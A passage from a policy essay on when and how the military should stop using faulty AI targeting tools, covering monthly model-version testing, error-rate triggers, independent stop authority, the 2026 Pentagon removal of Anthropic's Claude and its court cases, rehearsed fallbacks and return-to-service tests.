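
### When the model changes every month

Under the Pentagon's 30-day goal for adopting new models, the brigade could get a new model every month. Kane and Chaudhry argue that constantly changing models have made "test now, deploy forever" obsolete, and the brigade example supports their argument.

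Suppose a new version arrives on the first of each month, and the reviewers finish the previous month's sample a week later. If the March version was wrong 6 percent of the time, the count will probably reach the trigger in early April. By then the March version has made about 180 wrong labels instead of the expected 60, and the brigade has moved to the April version. Ordering the brigade to stop using the March version would have no effect, and ordering it to stop using the tool might withdraw a version with no fault. Because the version changes every month, the brigade never has more than a month's experience with the one it is using.

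The problem is worse for smaller units. A unit that can review only 50 labels a month could collect 300 in six months if the model stayed the same. If the count restarts with each version, the unit has to judge every version on 50 labels. A trigger of 4 errors gives nearly the same risk of a false stop in each test, 1.8 percent, but a version with a 6 percent error rate would pass 65 percent of the time.

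The brigade should therefore test each new version before switching to it, by running it on 300 stored images with known answers and rejecting it if it makes 12 or more errors. This takes minutes. Suppose one new version in ten has a 6 percent error rate. Over a year the brigade would receive 1.2 bad versions on average, each making 120 extra wrong labels in its month, for a total of 144. With the test, 5 percent of the bad versions get through, and the expected number of extra errors falls to about 7. If the test rejects a good version, the brigade only has to keep last month's model for another month.

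That result is only as good as the stored images. If they show desert and the brigade moves to a forest, the test will pass models that fail in the field, as Newport's trials passed torpedoes that ran too deep. The brigade would have to keep adding recent images, including every one the tool had got wrong, and withhold the set from the supplier, which might otherwise train the next model on it. The monthly sample is still needed as the only check on conditions that the stored images leave out. Its count should also carry over from one version of the tool to the next, so that two bad months in a row prompt questions about the supplier or the brigade's own test.

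### A decision-maker outside the program

A stop-use trigger does little good if the office that owns the system can explain away a failure or change the test, as the Army did when it let Colt test its rifles with stick powder. If design offices defend their own work, the official who can order a stop should not work for the office that bought the system or be judged on how many people use it.

The Pentagon has no obvious office to order a stop. Its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office both promotes AI and oversees its safety, and the independent testing office has lost most of its staff. The simplest arrangement would copy the Army's emergency messages, which require a decision by the chief or vice chief of staff, but a vice chief cannot follow hundreds of AI tools. An independent tester could be allowed to impose a short stop, for example 72 hours, and the vice chief would then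 confirm it, narrow it or lift it with a written reason.

The main objection is that outsiders face no consequences for stopping a useful system. A tester takes the blame if a faulty tool kills someone, but hardly anyone will blame the tester for soldiers who died because a good tool was switched off. If the testers at Boscombe Down had been able to veto use of the Chinook, troops in Northern Ireland might have lost their transport. This objection is serious against a permanent veto but much weaker against a stop that lapses in three days. The commander in the field should also be able to override a stop in an emergency, as Army rules already allow, if the override has an end date and goes to the vice chief.

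Any unit should also be free to stop using a tool without the program's permission, and to report why. That alone will not be enough. Admirals Nimitz and Christie both had the power to stop using the same exploder, but they did so about nine months apart.

Suppliers often learn of a fault first, as Colt did with ball powder. They should have to report it by a deadline, but that does not mean they should have the power to stop the system. The Pentagon's strongest argument in its dispute with Anthropic was about that power.

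### The removal of Claude

In 2026 the Pentagon removed an AI model that its staffs were using in a war. It did so because of a dispute over contract terms, not a fault in the model, but the case is the best evidence so far of how long it takes to withdraw an AI system that other software depends on.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of the appeals court's opinion, reports that Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January Hegseth directed the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On February 24 he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept the language. Anthropic refused on February 26.

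The Pentagon held that a supplier must not "insert itself into the chain of command" by restricting lawful uses of a critical capability (Fortune, 2026). Amodei replied that the two exceptions concerned broad areas of use and "not operational decision-making". Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk, which also kept contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Days since the president's order |
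|---|---|---|
| February 27 | Trump tells most agencies to stop using Anthropic's products at once and gives the Pentagon six months | 0 |
| March 6 | The Pentagon's chief information officer orders removal "as soon as practical", within 180 days at most | 7 |
| March 17 | The Pentagon's chief AI officer expects to need more than a month just to start the transition | 18 |
| September 2 | The 180 days run out | 187 |
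| September 10 | About 90 percent of the work has moved to other models | 195 |
| September 30 | Expected completion | 215 |

PBS reported the president's order. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) gives the March 17 estimate, and Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) gives the September figures. The 90 percent is an estimate for classified systems by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. He also said the Maven work had moved "months ago". If the department kept to his schedule, the whole removal took about seven months.

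The work was slow because the model was only one part of the system. The Jerusalem Post reported that Maven used many prompts and workflows built with Anthropic's tools, and instructions written for one model may not work well with another. The military was also using Claude in the war with Iran, which began the day after the president's order. TechRepublic's *Pentagon Used Anthropic’s Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban* describes staffs relying on it to summarize documents and manage supplies.

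A safety stop would probably take less than seven months. Nobody thought Claude was dangerous to the troops using it, so the Pentagon could build a replacement before switching the old model off. If it had found a serious fault, the Pentagon could have blocked access in minutes and sent its analysts back to slower methods. But there is no public evidence that anyone had rehearsed working without Claude, and the chief AI officer's estimate suggests that no substitute was ready in March. A commander choosing between a faulty tool and an unrehearsed procedure during a war will be tempted to keep the tool. In the brigade's example, a seven-month delay at 120 extra errors a month would add 840 wrong labels.

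The courts have split over the blacklisting of Anthropic, which the Pentagon had designated under two laws. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, blocked one of the designations. She found it unlawful retaliation for the company's speech and said the company had been denied due process, according to a CNN report quoted in *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War* (CDR Salamander, 2026). She left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude (*The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, Popular AI, 2026). A week later a senior Pentagon official said the blacklist still stood (*Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*, Curi, 2026).

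On September 25 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, voted two to one to uphold the other designation. The majority found "ample support" for the view that keeping Claude in the department's systems was a national security risk of the kind the law covers. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). A bipartisan group of 17 former officials supported the request (Vincent, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision...*, 2026). The petition was still pending on November 20, when Morse predicted that the court would probably grant it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

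A stop-use rule should keep the distinction drawn in this litigation between ceasing to use a product and penalizing the company that makes it. A supplier that expects to be blacklisted whenever the military stops using its model has a reason to hide faults. The rule should treat a stop as a technical decision that carries no penalty by itself, and reserve penalties for suppliers that conceal what they know.

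### A rehearsed fallback and smaller stops

Michael concluded from the dispute that it was a mistake for the Pentagon to have been "solely reliant on one model", whichever company made it. A second model is a good fallback if a supplier fails or a fault is peculiar to one model, but a poorer one for faults that several models share because they learned from similar data. For targeting, the force also needs a way of working without any model, and its staff have to practice it.

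If wartime pressure kept faulty weapons in service, the requirement to keep a fallback is the most important part of the rule, and also the easiest to cut from a budget. Officers will object that time spent practicing the old way is time lost on the new one, and that keeping a second model approved doubles the testing. But a staff could practice by working without its AI tools for one day every three months, which is only a little over 1 percent of its days. It would also learn how much slower it is by hand, which the commander needs to know to choose a sensible trigger. The Navy got through the Osprey grounding partly because it had not yet retired its last 15 Greyhounds.

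Partial stops further reduce what a unit loses by stopping. The brigade could keep using its tool to find vehicles but hide the hostile label, or turn off labeling only at night if the errors cluster then. Partial stops can confuse people, as the Patriot standby rule did in 2003, so the force should write them in advance, practice them with the crews, and give each one a condition that a crew can check for itself. The warning about "very long run times" that reached Dhahran gave no number of hours, so crews could not tell when it applied.

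### The deadline and the way back

The Army's procedure allows up to five days to send an emergency message once an official has judged the risk to be high, which is quick for a truck. The brigade's AI tool makes about 100 labels a day, so if its error rate were 6 percent instead of 2, it would make about 20 extra wrong labels in five days. At the same error rates, a system that produced 1,000 targets a day, the pace of the first day in Iran, would produce about 200 extra wrong targets. It makes more sense to set the deadline in outputs than in days. The brigade might require a decision before the tool makes its next 200 labels, and impose a partial stop automatically if nobody has decided by then.

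An order to stop using an AI tool should also name the test the tool must pass to return to service. Otherwise, people who believe in the system will resist the stop, as Christie did. For the brigade, the repaired version would have to get the images that caused the stop right, and then make fewer than 12 errors on 300 images that its developers had never seen. Passing only the old images would prove little, because a developer can train a model to get those particular images right without fixing the underlying fault.

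If troops need the tool back quickly, the brigade can shorten the delay by finding 300 new test images and checking their labels in advance. That preparation takes most of the time, and running the images takes only minutes. Someone other than the developer should run the test. For the first month after the tool returns, the reviewers should also check a larger sample than usual, in case the repair has exposed another fault, as repairs to the Mark 14 torpedo did.
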